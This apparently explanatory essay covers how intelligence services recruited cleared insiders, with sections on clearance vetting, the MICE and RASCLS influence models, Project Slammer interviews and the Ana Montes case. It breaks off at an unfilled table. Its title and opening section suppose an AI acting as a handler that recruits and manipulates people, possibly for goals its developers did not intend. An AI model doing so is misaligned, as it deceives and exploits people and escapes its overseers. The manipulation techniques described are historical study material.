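# How foreign intelligence services recruited people with security clearances, and what the cases imply about an AI acting as handler

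## Security clearances, recruiters and the four motives

Espionage is the secret passing of a state's protected information to someone with no right to it, usually another government. States try to prevent it by deciding in advance who may see their secrets. In the United States, an agency investigates a person's background before granting a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. The main levels are Secret and Top Secret. Some intelligence is also classed as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which people may see only if an agency has approved them for that particular material.

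Some people who passed this process went on to spy. CIA officer Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets to Moscow, and Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave secrets to Cuba. Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, use the term "insider spy" for someone whom an organisation has vetted, cleared and put in a position of trust, and who then betrays that trust. The insider usually works with a handler, typically an officer of the foreign service, who sets the spy's tasks and pays, reassures and protects them.

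Much of a handler's work is conversation, so these old cases now bear on artificial intelligence. An AI handler would be an AI system that did some or all of this work, either for an intelligence service or in pursuit of a goal its developers did not intend. How much of the work an AI could do depends on what human handlers did for their agents and what sort of people the agents were.

### How a clearance decision works

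Investigators collect facts about an applicant. Adjudicators, officials with training for the task, then weigh the facts and decide.

The applicant supplies the first facts on a security questionnaire and in an interview with an investigator. Some agencies also require a medical or psychological evaluation or a polygraph test. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance* lists separate directives on the polygraph, the duty of cleared people to report certain matters, and the use of public social media posts. For the investigation itself, the government's *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* cites the Federal Investigative Standards of 2012.

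Adjudicators work from the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*. The Director of National Intelligence signed them as Security Executive Agent in December 2016, and they took effect in June 2017. The Department of Energy, in a rule that aligned its own regulations with them, dates the previous set to 1997, so agencies cleared the spies of the 1970s and 1980s under older criteria.

The current guidelines have thirteen headings: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, financial considerations, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each heading lists facts that raise an adjudicator's concern and facts that lessen it. Five of the headings bear most directly on recruitment by a foreign service.

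| Guideline | Facts that raise concern | Facts that lessen it |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance | Support for espionage, sabotage or terrorism; sympathy with people who commit them | The person did not know of a group's unlawful aims and left on learning of them |
| Foreign influence | A foreign relative, friend or business partner who creates a heightened risk of pressure; failure to report such ties | Contact so casual and rare that it carries little risk; prompt reporting |
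| Sexual behaviour | Conduct that leaves the person open to coercion | The conduct no longer gives anyone a hold over the person |
| Personal conduct | False or missing answers to investigators; secrets that could damage the person's standing | A prompt correction before anyone confronts the person |
| Financial considerations | Unpaid debts; spending beyond one's means; wealth with no known source | Job loss, illness or divorce caused the debt, and the person acted responsibly |

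Adjudicators weigh a person's whole life, good and bad, so a bad fact is not automatically disqualifying. Officials call this the whole-person concept. The adjudicator considers how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, whether they took part willingly, their motive, whether they have changed, whether the conduct leaves room for pressure or blackmail, and how likely it is to recur. A youthful offence followed by years of steady conduct may count for little. One grave fact may be enough for a refusal, and so may a run of small lapses that would not be disqualifying individually.

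An adjudicator may approve an applicant only when access is "clearly consistent" with the interests of the United States, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Instead of refusing, the adjudicator can approve with a warning that the person may lose the clearance after further incidents, or can recommend an exception where the concern is serious but the agency can manage the specific risk.

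A successful applicant is found to be an "acceptable security risk", a phrase the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also uses to explain the decision in *The Adjudicative Process* (2021). The finding is modest because officials can find signs of disloyalty but cannot establish loyalty. The Security Executive Agent concedes that "there is no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators. Officials also depend on the applicant's candour, so they treat a deliberate lie on the form as serious, whatever it conceals.

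A clearance is a judgement on a person's past conduct and present ties. The adjudicator also asks whether past misconduct will recur, but someone who has never dealt with a foreign service has no such conduct to judge. Charney and Irvin think this is the usual situation. On rare occasions, they write, an employer hires someone who is already hiding an intention to spy, but more commonly the employee later falls into circumstances that make spying look reasonable or even attractive. *Psychology of Espionage*, an article that the CIA published, describes an acute personal crisis as one of the essential motivators and says the spy sees espionage at the time as a logical solution or the only way out. Such a crisis can come many years after the investigator has closed the file. Agencies now try to catch changes after the investigation through continuous vetting, which consists of automated, ongoing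 checks on people who already hold clearances.

### Agents, handlers, volunteers and recruits

In intelligence work, an agent is a person who secretly passes information to a foreign service, unlike an "FBI agent", who is a government officer. The officer who directs the agent is the handler, or in the CIA's term the case officer. Burkett (2013), in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, notes that the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence service, often used "agent" for both roles.

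Agents are either recruits, whom a foreign service, a friend or a relative approached first, or volunteers, who made the first approach themselves. Intelligence officers also call volunteers "walk-ins", because some have literally walked into an embassy. Petkus (2010), in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*, describes walk-ins as people who in effect recruit themselves. The service doesn't have to find them, but a volunteer may be a "dangle", whom the other side has sent to feed the service false information or to identify its officers.

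In a false-flag approach, the recruiter lies about which country or cause the information is for. An officer might claim to represent a friendly state, or a political movement the target admires, while the documents go elsewhere. The agent knows he is breaking the rules and may know he is spying, but is wrong about who benefits. Petkus places the technique at the point where the officer tries to get the target to commit.

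### The recruitment cycle

The OSS taught recruitment only briefly during the Second World War. Burkett found from its syllabuses that two of the fifty blocks of instruction in the Advanced Training School dealt with recruiting and handling agents. Trainees also received a page advising them to learn a man's interests, weaknesses, religion and politics before approaching him, to sound him out with half-suggestions, to let any concrete proposal come from him, and to leave themselves a way out if he refused. The last line, in capitals, was an instruction not to try to buy people.

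The CIA now teaches a set procedure, the agent recruitment cycle. Burkett lists six steps.

1. Spotting. The officer identifies people who could supply information that analysts or policymakers need.
2. Assessing. The officer finds out whether a person has "placement and access", that is, a job and permissions that bring the wanted information within reach, and begins to judge motives, vulnerabilities and suitability.
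3. Developing. The officer builds a relationship, keeps assessing, and explores whether the person will respond to a first small request for information.
4. Recruiting. The officer asks, and the person agrees to work for the service. CIA trainers tell officers to put the benefits first when they make this pitch.
5. Training and handling. The officer teaches the agent how to work securely, meets him, gives him tasks and questions him about what he has learned.
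6. Turnover or termination. The officer passes the agent to a successor or ends the relationship.

Petkus instead counts five stages, treating development as part of recruitment. He also points out that the scheme assumes the officer makes the first move. A volunteer has already chosen to spy and arrives near the fourth step, so the service must then assess the volunteer quickly, knowing the offer may be a trap.

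The fifth step can last for years, and the longer it lasts, the greater the chance that someone notices the relationship. For each hour on the street, Burkett writes, a case officer spends many more writing up the last meeting and preparing the next. The agent has to keep performing in the job that gives him access while travelling securely to meetings and answering new questions. Some agents burn out or break down, and others make so many mistakes that the officer suspends contact for the safety of both. Petkus also describes tension between headquarters and the case officer. Headquarters wants answers, but the officer has learned to put the agent's protection first and knows that each question may push the agent beyond his normal access.

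A service's promises to an agent also matter once the agent is caught. Petkus cites a CIA memorandum of May 1963, written after the Soviet Union had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who had spied for Britain and the United States. The memorandum argued that the CIA had to show concern for Penkovsky, chiefly because future agents would hesitate if the agency seemed to abandon him.

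### MICE, letter by letter

According to Burkett, the average CIA case officer would give four reasons people spy: money, ideology, compromise and ego, known by the acronym MICE.

Money as a motive covers both greed and the wish for things money can buy, such as a child's schooling, medical treatment or a way out of a bad place. Most officers think of this motive first, and it is the most common one in counts of Americans caught during the Cold War. Charney and Irvin report that Terry Thompson, a CIA research psychologist, suggested that the taste for risk that draws some people into intelligence careers may also lead them into bad financial decisions, and so leave them needing cash. Case officers can also use money to control a source. Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Ankara, sold documents to Germany in the Second World War. His case officer later wrote that he deliberately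 counted out the notes slowly and felt that this gave him a certain power over Bazna. Petkus relates that the notes turned out to be counterfeit.

Ideology means a shared set of beliefs about how the world is or ought to be. Kim Philby, an officer of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, worked for the Soviet Union from 1933 without pay, and Montes took no salary from Cuba. Burkett says that most CIA recruiters truly respect only ideological agents, and that counterintelligence officers fear them more than agents who spy for money. An agent who professes a belief can be deceiving himself about his motives. Penkovsky called himself a soldier for freedom, but his father's service in the anti-Bolshevik White army had blocked his career. He asked his handlers for an American general's commission and a photograph of himself in American uniform. Petkus sees more ego than ideology in that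 request.

The C stands for compromise or coercion, meaning blackmail. The best-known method is the honey trap, in which a service sends someone to seduce the target and then threatens exposure. Blackmail does not have to involve sex, however. Soviet secret police recruited informers by threatening to punish them for petty crimes such as stealing fence wood to burn during the siege of Leningrad, and the FBI used a Russian diplomat's illegal vodka dealings to approach him. A target may also make himself vulnerable by making a mistake and then asking a foreign service to help him escape punishment.

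American police and the FBI routinely press informants with a choice between jail and cooperation. Burkett says CIA training discourages this method because coerced agents tend to be angry and resentful, and do just enough to avoid the threatened punishment. Abroad, where agent and officer may both be breaking local law by meeting, a coerced agent also has more chances to betray or attack the officer. Charney and Irvin reach the same view from psychology. They argue that a coerced spy wants to escape punishment, not to please the handler, and will break free as soon as he can. The CIA's doctrine is a judgment about what works, and other services have judged differently. Petkus notes that some have used blackmail and threats against families.

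Ego, the last letter, is the most loosely defined of the four motives. Some writers read the E as excitement, but Burkett thinks that thrills fade quickly and that self-regard and the closely related motive of revenge matter more. His examples are a diplomat with a grievance, a military officer passed over for promotion, an intelligence officer sidelined for drinking, and a policeman who has to moonlight as a security guard. Charney and Irvin argue that ego could cover every motive except coercion, since people also use money and belief to support their opinion of themselves.

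Three of the four motives correspond to adjudicative guidelines: money to financial considerations, ideology to allegiance, and compromise to sexual behaviour and personal conduct. No guideline deals specifically with wounded pride.

Nobody has established who invented the acronym MICE. The earliest printed source that Charney and Irvin could name is *On the Wrong Side* (1988), the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who worked in Tokyo under cover as a journalist and defected to the United States in 1979. They say the idea was probably common before he published it, and they take his "ego" to mean a desire for challenge and adventure. Other accounts conflict. Petkus calls the origin uncertain and quotes the reference author Leo D. Carl, who describes MICE as a KGB acronym. In the broadcast *Why Do People Become Spies*, made after the FBI broke up John Walker's Navy spy ring in 1985,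 the reporter John Dancy said American counterintelligence "had always used" it. A writer for ChinaFile credits the FBI.

### Burkett's case against MICE

Burkett accepts that the four motives may explain how espionage begins, but he doubts they explain why some agents continue for decades. A debt or a grievance may lead someone to start spying, he argues, but debts get paid and anger fades. An agent who continues after that must have some other reason, which MICE leaves out.

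Burkett also thinks the acronym teaches handlers bad habits. An officer who looks for weaknesses comes to see the agent as a flawed person to be controlled, and relies on whatever he can measure, usually money. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, a post-war operations officer who repeatedly saw American case officers cut off agents' funds to enforce discipline. When the tactic succeeded, it made agents dependent on the payments, left those who had believed in the work feeling like hired help, and often produced unreliable information.

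Burkett would have officers judge their influence over an agent instead. They would ask whether he says where he gets his information, whether he refuses certain subjects, and whether he will admit that he does not know something. They would also ask whether he has handed over material that would ruin him if his own side found out, and how closely he follows instructions about meetings.

To explain how to gain that influence, Burkett draws on Robert Cialdini, a psychologist who studied how salespeople, fundraisers and con artists get others to comply. Burkett's colleague Steve Kleinman arranged the initials of Cialdini's six principles into a second acronym, RASCLS.

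| Principle | The tendency it names | How a case officer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel bound to return a favour | Help early on with a visa or a minor problem, then ask for something back |
| Authority | People defer to those who seem powerful or expert | Look the part, and suggest the backing of a strong organisation |
| Scarcity | People want what may soon be gone | Present the offer as a fleeting chance to act on stated beliefs |
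| Commitment and consistency | People try to stay in line with what they have already said and done | Ask first for something minor, such as an internal telephone directory, and later for more |
| Liking | People agree more readily with those who resemble and praise them | Find common ground, flatter, and become a friend and then a confidant |
| Social proof | People who are unsure copy others | Mention other agents who did the same thing and succeeded |

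In his account of a long relationship, he emphasizes liking most. He wants the agent to come to believe that the officer is one of the few people who understand him, perhaps the only one, and to look forward to meetings for that reason.

Burkett rereads some well-known cases in this light. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, began selling secrets to the CIA in Vienna in 1953, and the usual explanation is that he had a wife and a mistress to support. Burkett adds that his case officer, George Kisevalter, reminded Popov of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. Kisevalter also helped him look competent at his official job and encouraged his belief that the state had betrayed the Russian peasants. Ames meant to sell information to the Soviets once, and Burkett credits a KGB officer with turning the sale into a partnership for Ames's own protection.

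The evidence for RASCLS is weaker than Burkett's confidence in it. He prefers it to MICE partly because it comes from decades of experiments, whereas Charney and Irvin say that no scientific research lies behind MICE. But the experiments concerned everyday requests, which differ considerably from a request to commit treason. In Cialdini's own illustration, a Boy Scout offered him a five-dollar circus ticket and, when he hesitated, one-dollar chocolate bars, of which he bought two. The article's closest example to a high-stakes case comes from the Korean War, when Chinese interrogators got captured American airmen to write small criticisms of the United States, then had them expand and defend the statements until some confessed to war crimes that had not happened. Those men were prisoners, however, whereas an agent can usually stop meeting the handler.

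Burkett also chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, and he doesn't count how many agents officers won or lost with either method. Charney and Irvin complain that the MICE categories are so general that an analyst can make almost any behaviour fit them. The same is true of reciprocation, authority and liking, which are present in nearly every working relationship, including those that involve no betrayal.

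## Project Slammer: what convicted spies said about themselves

Court files and news reports are good evidence of what a spy stole and how much he earned, but poor evidence of what he was thinking. In the 1980s, American intelligence agencies began Project Slammer, a study in which they interviewed convicted spies, most of them in maximum-security prisons, about their lives from childhood and their dealings with foreign handlers.

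### How the researchers worked

Neil Hibler, the Air Force major who became the project's director, set out the plan in *Understanding Espionage*, a proposal that the CIA released in 2010. He took the method of interviewing offenders from the FBI's Behavioral Science Unit, which had used it to learn about serial murderers. He also drew on the psychologists who screened CIA applicants. They had noticed that a number of spies were psychologically unremarkable compared with their colleagues, and suspected that events in the spies' lives had set off the crime. Hibler himself hypothesized that personality and circumstances together produced "a compelling sense of entitlement".

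Hibler wanted typical, fairly recent cases because he thought sensational spies were too rare to teach much about future ones. Agencies would nominate spies who had exhausted their appeals, and each would receive immunity from further prosecution for the offence. Two behavioural scientists and two security investigators would take a life history, give psychological tests and videotape the interviews. If an agency had tested the spy when it hired him, they would compare the two sets of results to see how he had changed. The plan was to try the method on one spy, refine it on four more and then continue indefinitely. Hibler expected the first year to cost about $35,000.

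He also saw that convicted felons may refuse to talk or may lie. He thought those who did talk wanted to raise their self-esteem or ease their guilt. His remedy was to interview spouses, lovers and co-workers as well, and to offer them immunity and anonymity. A wife or colleague could contradict a false story about debts or a quarrel at the office, but could say little about what the man had privately believed.

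Accounts of the project's dates differ. Ursula Wilder's CIA article *Psychology of Espionage* gives 1983 as the start, which may refer to planning. The research organisation MITRE, which later analysed the Slammer interviews for the government, gives 1985 to 1998. Charney and Irvin trace the project to a commission that the Defense Secretary set up in June 1985, a month after the arrest of the Navy spy John Walker. The commission, under the retired general Richard Stilwell, wanted clearance rules to be based on evidence. It also led to PERSEREC, the Defense Department centre that keeps a statistical database of American spies.

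The number of spies interviewed for Project Slammer grew over time. Fischer counted thirty in *Espionage*, an article for the Defense Department's Security Institute from the early 1990s. MITRE's *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research* gives the final figures. Staff from eight federal agencies interviewed 45 convicted spies for an average of 14 hours each, and spoke to 38 relatives, co-workers and others close to 26 of them. For the other 19 spies, there was no such interview to compare with their own account.

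### What the spies believed when they began

The project's best-known product is a short bulletin, the Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990). The researchers finished it in December 1989 and called it work in progress. The staff circulated it in April 1990 to a security forum that advised the Director of Central Intelligence. It was originally secret but is now public. All the spies it covered were men, and most had volunteered to spy.

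Project Slammer described how a spy sees himself when he starts spying. He thinks he is special, perhaps unique, and deserves better than he has. He does not think he is a bad person. He believes he is only doing what others often do, and that spying takes nothing away from the good work he does in his government job. He also thinks security rules do not really apply to him. Several of these beliefs resemble the entitlement that Hibler had proposed before the interviews began, so the researchers may have been more inclined to hear it.

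The spy also sees his choices narrowing until espionage looks reasonable. Fischer gives the example of Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee with a history of psychiatric treatment. Dolce told the interviewers that his mother had died suddenly around the time he began to spy. About a year later doctors diagnosed his wife with cancer, and he did most of his spying during the three years before her death.

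Planning the crime makes it easier for the spy to accept. He discovers that he can get round the safeguards, and concludes that the government would protect the information better if it mattered. He regards the crime as victimless. In Burkett's terms, many of these spies had supplied their own social proof and justification before any foreign officer could offer them.

Fischer reports that the psychologists repeatedly found two nearly opposite personality types. The larger group was dominant, manipulative and self-serving, and Fischer suggests John Walker and the spy-ring organiser Clyde Conrad as examples. The smaller group, in which Fischer places Walker's son Michael, was passive and easily influenced and had low self-esteem. "My father got me involved in espionage through years of careful grooming," Michael said in prison. Several spies had suffered severe abuse as children.

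William Kampiles, a former CIA watch officer who stole a CIA manual, described his crime in two ways. He told the Slammer interviewers that someone from outside his office could perhaps have stopped him by sitting him down and asking what was wrong. Wilder quotes him saying that a small part of him had wanted something "a bit uncontrolled, almost suicidal". Both accounts may be true, but an agency would draw different lessons from them.

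### After the first contact

Most of the spies were anxious when they first met a foreign intelligence service, and some were also thrilled. The Intelligence Community Staff reported that once a relationship had developed, spying became "much more bearable", and it continued and sometimes flourished.

The bulletin's wording leaves the cause open, because it refers to a relationship with the espionage itself as well as with the foreign service. A good handler may have calmed these men, or they may have got used to a crime that nobody had noticed. Wilder gives more credit to the foreign officers, who are trained to appear as generous and safe patrons. She writes that some worsen a target's personal crisis before they recruit him, and that handlers keep exploiting his weaknesses afterwards. She cites Slammer reports from 1992 and 1993 for her general account of personality, crisis and opportunity,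 but she doesn't link the point about handlers to particular interviews.

Some spies lost their calm as the glamour faded and the strain grew, and a few broke off contact. Others thought of offering to work for the American side against their handlers, usually because they had lost their access to secrets or felt a need to prove themselves. The researchers wrote that a spy who offers to change sides is negotiating, whereas a spy worn down by stress wants to confess, though both hoped to escape punishment.

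Neither kind knew how to approach the authorities, and even asking how was risky enough to scare them away. The researchers suggested that the intelligence agencies consider a procedure to make the approach easier.

Many of the spies confided in people close to them and sometimes enlisted them, which made former wives, lovers and friends a useful source for investigators. John Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI. According to the bulletin, the spies felt remorse only after arrest, and it was about their own suffering and the pain they had caused their families, hardly at all about the damage to national security.

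### A plan formed after the clearance

The most important finding for vetting is that the subjects "almost invariably" conceived of espionage after they were already in a position of trust. Fischer makes the stronger claim that none of the thirty spies interviewed by then had taken a trusted job intending to betray it, and that some turned to espionage years after starting work. Even a careful investigator cannot discover a plan that an applicant has not yet made. The researchers still valued initial screening but thought that updates and monitoring deserved more attention, and Fischer said the project would publish reports on topics including "monitoring and continuous evaluation".

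The interviews also suggested that checks on serving employees would fail if they relied on asking the employee. Spies explained new wealth or foreign travel with false stories, and the few people who questioned them accepted the answers. The spies regarded every security measure except the polygraph as an inconvenience. Heavy drinking and drug use were common among them, but mostly before or after their time in a trusted position, according to the Slammer data. Many had counted on co-workers not to notice or report them.

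The project drew its main advice from this, arguing that help for employees in a personal crisis, and colleagues willing to step in, would have prevented much of the damage. The interviews cannot establish that, because they include no employees who got help in a similar crisis, whether they then stayed loyal or spied.

The finding about timing has weaknesses too. A convicted man has a reason to deny planning his crime, since a sudden decision under pressure sounds better than years of preparation. A foreign service that recruits a student and then tells him to apply for a cleared job would produce the opposite sequence, but the sample was mostly volunteers and so was unlikely to include such a person.

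Wilder notes that spies who were never caught may have different habits from the men in prison, although many of those men had also been sure they were too skilled to be caught. A larger gap is the lack of a comparison with loyal employees. MITRE's analysts reduced the interviews to 679 variables and compared the spies with national averages, but they still needed funds to collect the same data on cleared people presumed loyal. Without that data, nobody can tell how many loyal officers also think they are special, underpaid and above the rules.

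Spies are so rare that they would be a tiny fraction of the people flagged by even an accurate personality test. Wilder counts 20 espionage arrests in 1984 and 1985 together, which were exceptional years, and 1,220,678 active Top Secret clearances in 2015. Among that many clearance holders, a test that caught every spy but wrongly flagged one loyal person in a hundred would flag about 12,000 loyal people. The psychologist Carson Eoyang, whose 1994 work Charney and Irvin summarise, concluded that screening by traits would reject people who would never spy and pass others who would.

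Outsiders can check little of this. Many of the reports were classified or highly technical. The FBI owns the interviews, and since 2010 it has released the raw data only to researchers it approves.

### David Charney's three spies

Defence lawyers hired David Charney, a Virginia psychiatrist who had long treated intelligence employees, as a consultant for three accused spies: Earl Pitts and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, and Brian Regan, an Air Force sergeant who had tried to sell secrets to several countries. Charney (2010) writes in *True Psychology of the Insider Spy* that he could see each man for up to two hours a week for a year, which allowed far more time per person than Slammer's average of 14 hours. He believes the men cooperated partly because he was working for their defence. He also studied other American cases from published sources.

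Charney concluded that the decision to spy grows out of "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". The failure, such as a missed promotion or a bad year in a marriage, may look minor to everyone else. Other men in that state drink, have affairs or become depressed, while the spy blames his employer and takes revenge.

He divides what follows into ten stages. The table sets each beside the nearest finding from Slammer.

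| Charney's stage | Nearest Slammer finding |
|---|---|
| Sensitizing | Severe abuse in several childhoods |
| Stress and spiral | Options seem to narrow |
| Crisis, climax and resolution | Espionage looks reasonable, or the only way out |
| Post-recruitment | Anxiety eases as a relationship develops |
| Remorse, the "morning after" | None: spies felt remorse only after arrest |
| Active spy career | Spying continues, and some find it stressful |
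| Dormancy | Some break contact |
| Pre-arrest | None |
| Arrest and after | First remorse, mostly over personal costs |
| Brooding in jail | The interviews took place at this point |

The two accounts agree on most of the sequence. Charney worked separately from the government team, so the agreement lends some support to both. They differ on when remorse begins. Charney places it soon after recruitment, once the euphoria over the money and the welcome has worn off and the spy sees that he has failed again and now depends on his handler. The Slammer researchers may have used "remorse" only for guilt about the crime and counted an earlier wish to be free of it as stress. The distinction matters because a spy who is merely tired will want better terms than one who feels remorse.

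Three men are a very small basis for ten stages. NOIR4USA's *The Ten Life Stages of the Insider Spy*, a page on the website that promotes Charney's ideas, includes an endorsement from a fourth man, Jens Karney. He spied for East Germany while serving in the US Air Force under the name Jeffrey Carney. Karney wrote that the description made him tremble, but the site chose which testimonials to print.

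### A way out without prison

Charney wants the government to create the way out for spies that the Slammer researchers had only suggested it consider, which he calls the National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, or NOIR. Under the terms described in Stein's *Building a Better Mole Trap* (*Newsweek*, 2014), a spy who turned himself in and fully and truthfully described the damage would stay out of prison, and the government would not make his case public. He would lose his job and clearance for good and repay what he had cost. Stein's later article, *CIA, FBI Traitors Should Be Lured Back With Promise of No Jail*, adds heavy fines, lifelong monitoring of the man's finances and perhaps a new identity. The office would be located away from the agencies' headquarters so that his colleagues would not learn of his visit. NOIR4USA's *The Challenges and a New Solution* excludes spies whom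 the authorities have already caught.

Charney argues from national self-interest. In his view, agencies almost never find a spy through their own detective work and usually learn of him from a defector, after years of losses. A spy who gives himself up early ends those losses and can expose the officers who ran him.

His co-author Irvin, a former CIA officer, gives the Canadian naval officer Jeffrey Delisle as an example of someone the office could reach. Delisle was close to bankruptcy, had an injured daughter and had just learned of his wife's affair when he impulsively decided to spy for Russia. He regretted it almost at once. According to Irvin, his handler then made a thinly veiled threat against his children.

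Several veterans of counterintelligence rejected the plan when Stein asked them about it. Mike Rochford, a retired FBI spy catcher, thought it was incompatible with the rule of law. Kevin Hulbert, a former CIA operations officer, compared it to an amnesty for serial killers and pointed to Aldrich Ames, who was paid millions and whose betrayals led to executions. A third former official, a friend of Charney's, objected that the office would lower the barrier to spying, because an insider could sell secrets, get rich and surrender if the arrangement went wrong.

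Frank Figliuzzi, a former head of FBI counterintelligence, felt the same distaste at first but changed his mind. He thinks the plan would work best with the most damaging spies, such as Ames and Hanssen, because both had misgivings and stopped spying for a time. Other veterans doubted that it would attract spies who act out of belief.

Irvin answers the moral objection by pointing to the penalties and arguing that Delisle and Walker do not deserve the same sentence. He says less about the incentive to spy. Confiscation would remove some of the appeal of getting rich before surrendering, if the office could find the money, but anyone tempted to spy would still know that surrendering in time would keep him out of prison. Charney could reply that the threat of prison did little to stop Slammer's subjects because they thought detection unlikely. But neither his interviews nor Slammer's include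 the people whom that threat did stop, because they never became spies. Irvin acknowledges that nothing quite like the plan has ever been tried for espionage.

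## Ana Montes, Kendall Myers and Glenn Shriver: recruited first and vetted afterwards

Almost all the spies in Project Slammer conceived of espionage after they had gained a trusted job, but Ana Montes, Kendall Myers and Glenn Shriver already had handlers when investigators vetted them. Montes had agreed to help Cuba before she applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm. Myers was working for Cuba before the State Department gave him a clearance. Shriver took money from Chinese officers to apply for American government posts, but never got past the CIA's screening.

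### A friend at graduate school

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) is the fullest public account of Montes. It draws on more than 40 transcripts of her debriefings after her arrest and interviews with 78 officials, but censors blacked out much of the text before its release.

Montes received her first clearance before she had any contact with Cuba. She joined the Justice Department as a clerk typist in December 1979, and the FBI investigated her background in March 1980. People who knew her described her as loyal, very moral and extremely independent, and adjudicators found her eligible for Top Secret and SCI material. She became a paralegal and decided which government records the department could release.

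From 1982 Montes also studied part-time at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in Washington. There she grew angry at American support for the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Most of her teachers and fellow students felt the same way.

One of those students was Marta Rita Velazquez, a lawyer whose family, like Montes's, was Puerto Rican. According to the Spyscape podcast episode *The Queen of Cuba, Part 1*, Velazquez wrote an essay in 1983 praising Fidel Castro. Cuban intelligence noticed it and asked her to look for other promising students with pro-Cuban sympathies. A grand jury charged her with conspiracy in 2004, and prosecutors unsealed the charge in 2013. She has not stood trial, so the indictment's account remains an allegation.

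It is unclear how firmly Cuba had recruited her by then. RANE's *The Cuban Spy Network in the U.S. Government* (2013) reports that a Cuban officer formally recruited her in Mexico City. The journalist Tracey Eaton's *Indictment details spy accusations* (2013), which goes through the charge act by act, reports that she travelled there in September 1983 but the Cubans did not show up. A Cuban officer later told her that Mexican authorities had just detained two Cuban officials.

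Velazquez first appealed to Montes's politics. Over dinner in 1984 she told Montes that she had friends who could help her assist the people of Nicaragua. The friends, she said, needed someone to translate Spanish news articles into English, a legal task that required no secrets. In July she wrote to Montes as a "friend and comrade". In December the two women took the train to New York and met a Cuban intelligence officer who worked at Cuba's mission to the United Nations. Montes agreed at once to work through the Cubans to help Nicaragua, and promised to write a short autobiography and visit Cuba.

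A fellow student had done the spotting, the assessing and most of the developing in the recruitment cycle before an officer appeared. Montes knew she was dealing with Cubans, so this was not a false flag, but the cause they offered her was Nicaragua, about which she had already made up her mind. Each request followed from something she had said or done before, as in Burkett's commitment principle.

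### Havana, then a job application

In March 1985 Montes and Velazquez flew to Spain on what looked like a holiday. A Cuban contact gave them false passports, and they travelled through Prague to Cuba. There, according to the indictment, they learned to receive encrypted radio messages and asked their hosts for "practice" polygraph tests in case future government jobs required polygraphs. On the way home they posed for a photograph in Madrid as evidence of the holiday.

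Montes's work at the Justice Department gave her only narrow and mostly historical material, so she needed a job with access to better secrets. She applied to the DIA in June 1985 and started there at the end of September. Accounts differ on whether the Cubans chose the DIA for her. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Unsealed Indictment Charges Former U.S. Federal Employee with Conspiracy to Commit Espionage* repeats the allegation that Velazquez helped her get the post. During plea negotiations, Montes's own lawyer said that the Cubans had specifically directed her to the agency and helped with the application. Montes always denied this. She had applied to three other government agencies at about the same time, which fits either a general instruction to find classified work or her own plan to do so.

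Both versions come from people with a stake in them. The lawyer was bargaining over a sentence, and Montes wanted to be a partner who chose what to give. She told her debriefers that she had worked "with" the Cubans, and never suggested that she had worked "for" them.

### What the handlers gave her

From about January 1986 until late 1998, Montes met Cuban handlers in the Washington area every two or three weeks, usually in restaurants at weekends. Guards searched bags at random, so she took no documents out of the building. She memorised what she read and reported it aloud or in notes. Because she assumed the DIA could trace her computer use, she searched only for subjects her job could explain.

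Montes's handlers adapted to her. When she grew nervous about taking the train to New York, they sent someone to Washington. She disliked downtown because of street crime, so they chose restaurants elsewhere, near Metro stations. They also accepted her refusal to report on countries that did not interest her. In return, she let them manage the security of meetings and messages.

By the tests Burkett proposed for a handler's influence, Montes's relationship with the Cubans was strong, even though she set many of the terms. She refused some subjects openly and followed instructions on security. The Cubans gave up little by accepting her terms, because she was willing to work on their highest priority, American plans towards Cuba and the region. The inspector general's staff wrote that her conditions gave her significant control "in her mind".

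In 1988, according to the indictment, Velazquez provoked a quarrel with Montes and publicly ended their friendship. The Cubans made a special effort to assure Montes that they had complete confidence in her. The indictment also states that intelligence services often limit visible contact between their agents, so the handlers may have been comforting her over a break that suited them.

Cuban intelligence paid Montes no salary, and she said she would have refused one. The inspector general's staff found no credible evidence of payments approaching those that Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen received from Moscow, which does not rule out payments for expenses. Montes said her handlers were thoughtful, dedicated and sensitive to her needs, and that she felt "morally rewarded".

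Montes lost her original reason for spying in 1990, when Nicaraguans voted out the left-wing government. The DIA made her a full-time Nicaragua analyst the same year. She kept reporting and began looking for a way to work on Cuba, which she achieved in February 1993. She said the invasions of Grenada and Panama, together with the loss of Soviet support, had convinced her that Cuba was in danger. Burkett complained that the four motives explain why people start spying better than why they continue. Montes kept her conviction by shifting it to Cuba, whose representatives had supported her for years.

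Ideology was probably not Montes's only motive. Officials who studied her after the arrest also saw an immature, self-serving personality and a desire to retaliate against authority, though knowing she was a traitor may have coloured their judgement.

The DIA promoted Montes repeatedly, and officials there called her "Ms. Cuba". She briefed senior officials, won a place on a selective programme for analysts, and received a certificate of distinction from the Director of Central Intelligence. Her position gave Havana good intelligence. According to Courthouse News' *U.S. Claims State Dept. Official Was Cuban Spy*, prosecutors said that in 1994 she identified a covert American intelligence officer.

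Montes lived alone, seldom had colleagues to her home and dated only occasionally until her early forties, because she did not want personal relationships to interfere with the spying. She said she had sacrificed a normal life. At office birthday parties she fidgeted and left as soon as she could, and colleagues nicknamed her "la otra", the outsider. Her isolation reduced the risk that a confidant would turn her in, as John Walker's former wife did to him. It also made her handlers some of the few people she did not have to pretend with.

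### What each check found

Officials examined Montes at least eight times, and most of the checks came after her recruitment.

| Date | Check | What officials learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
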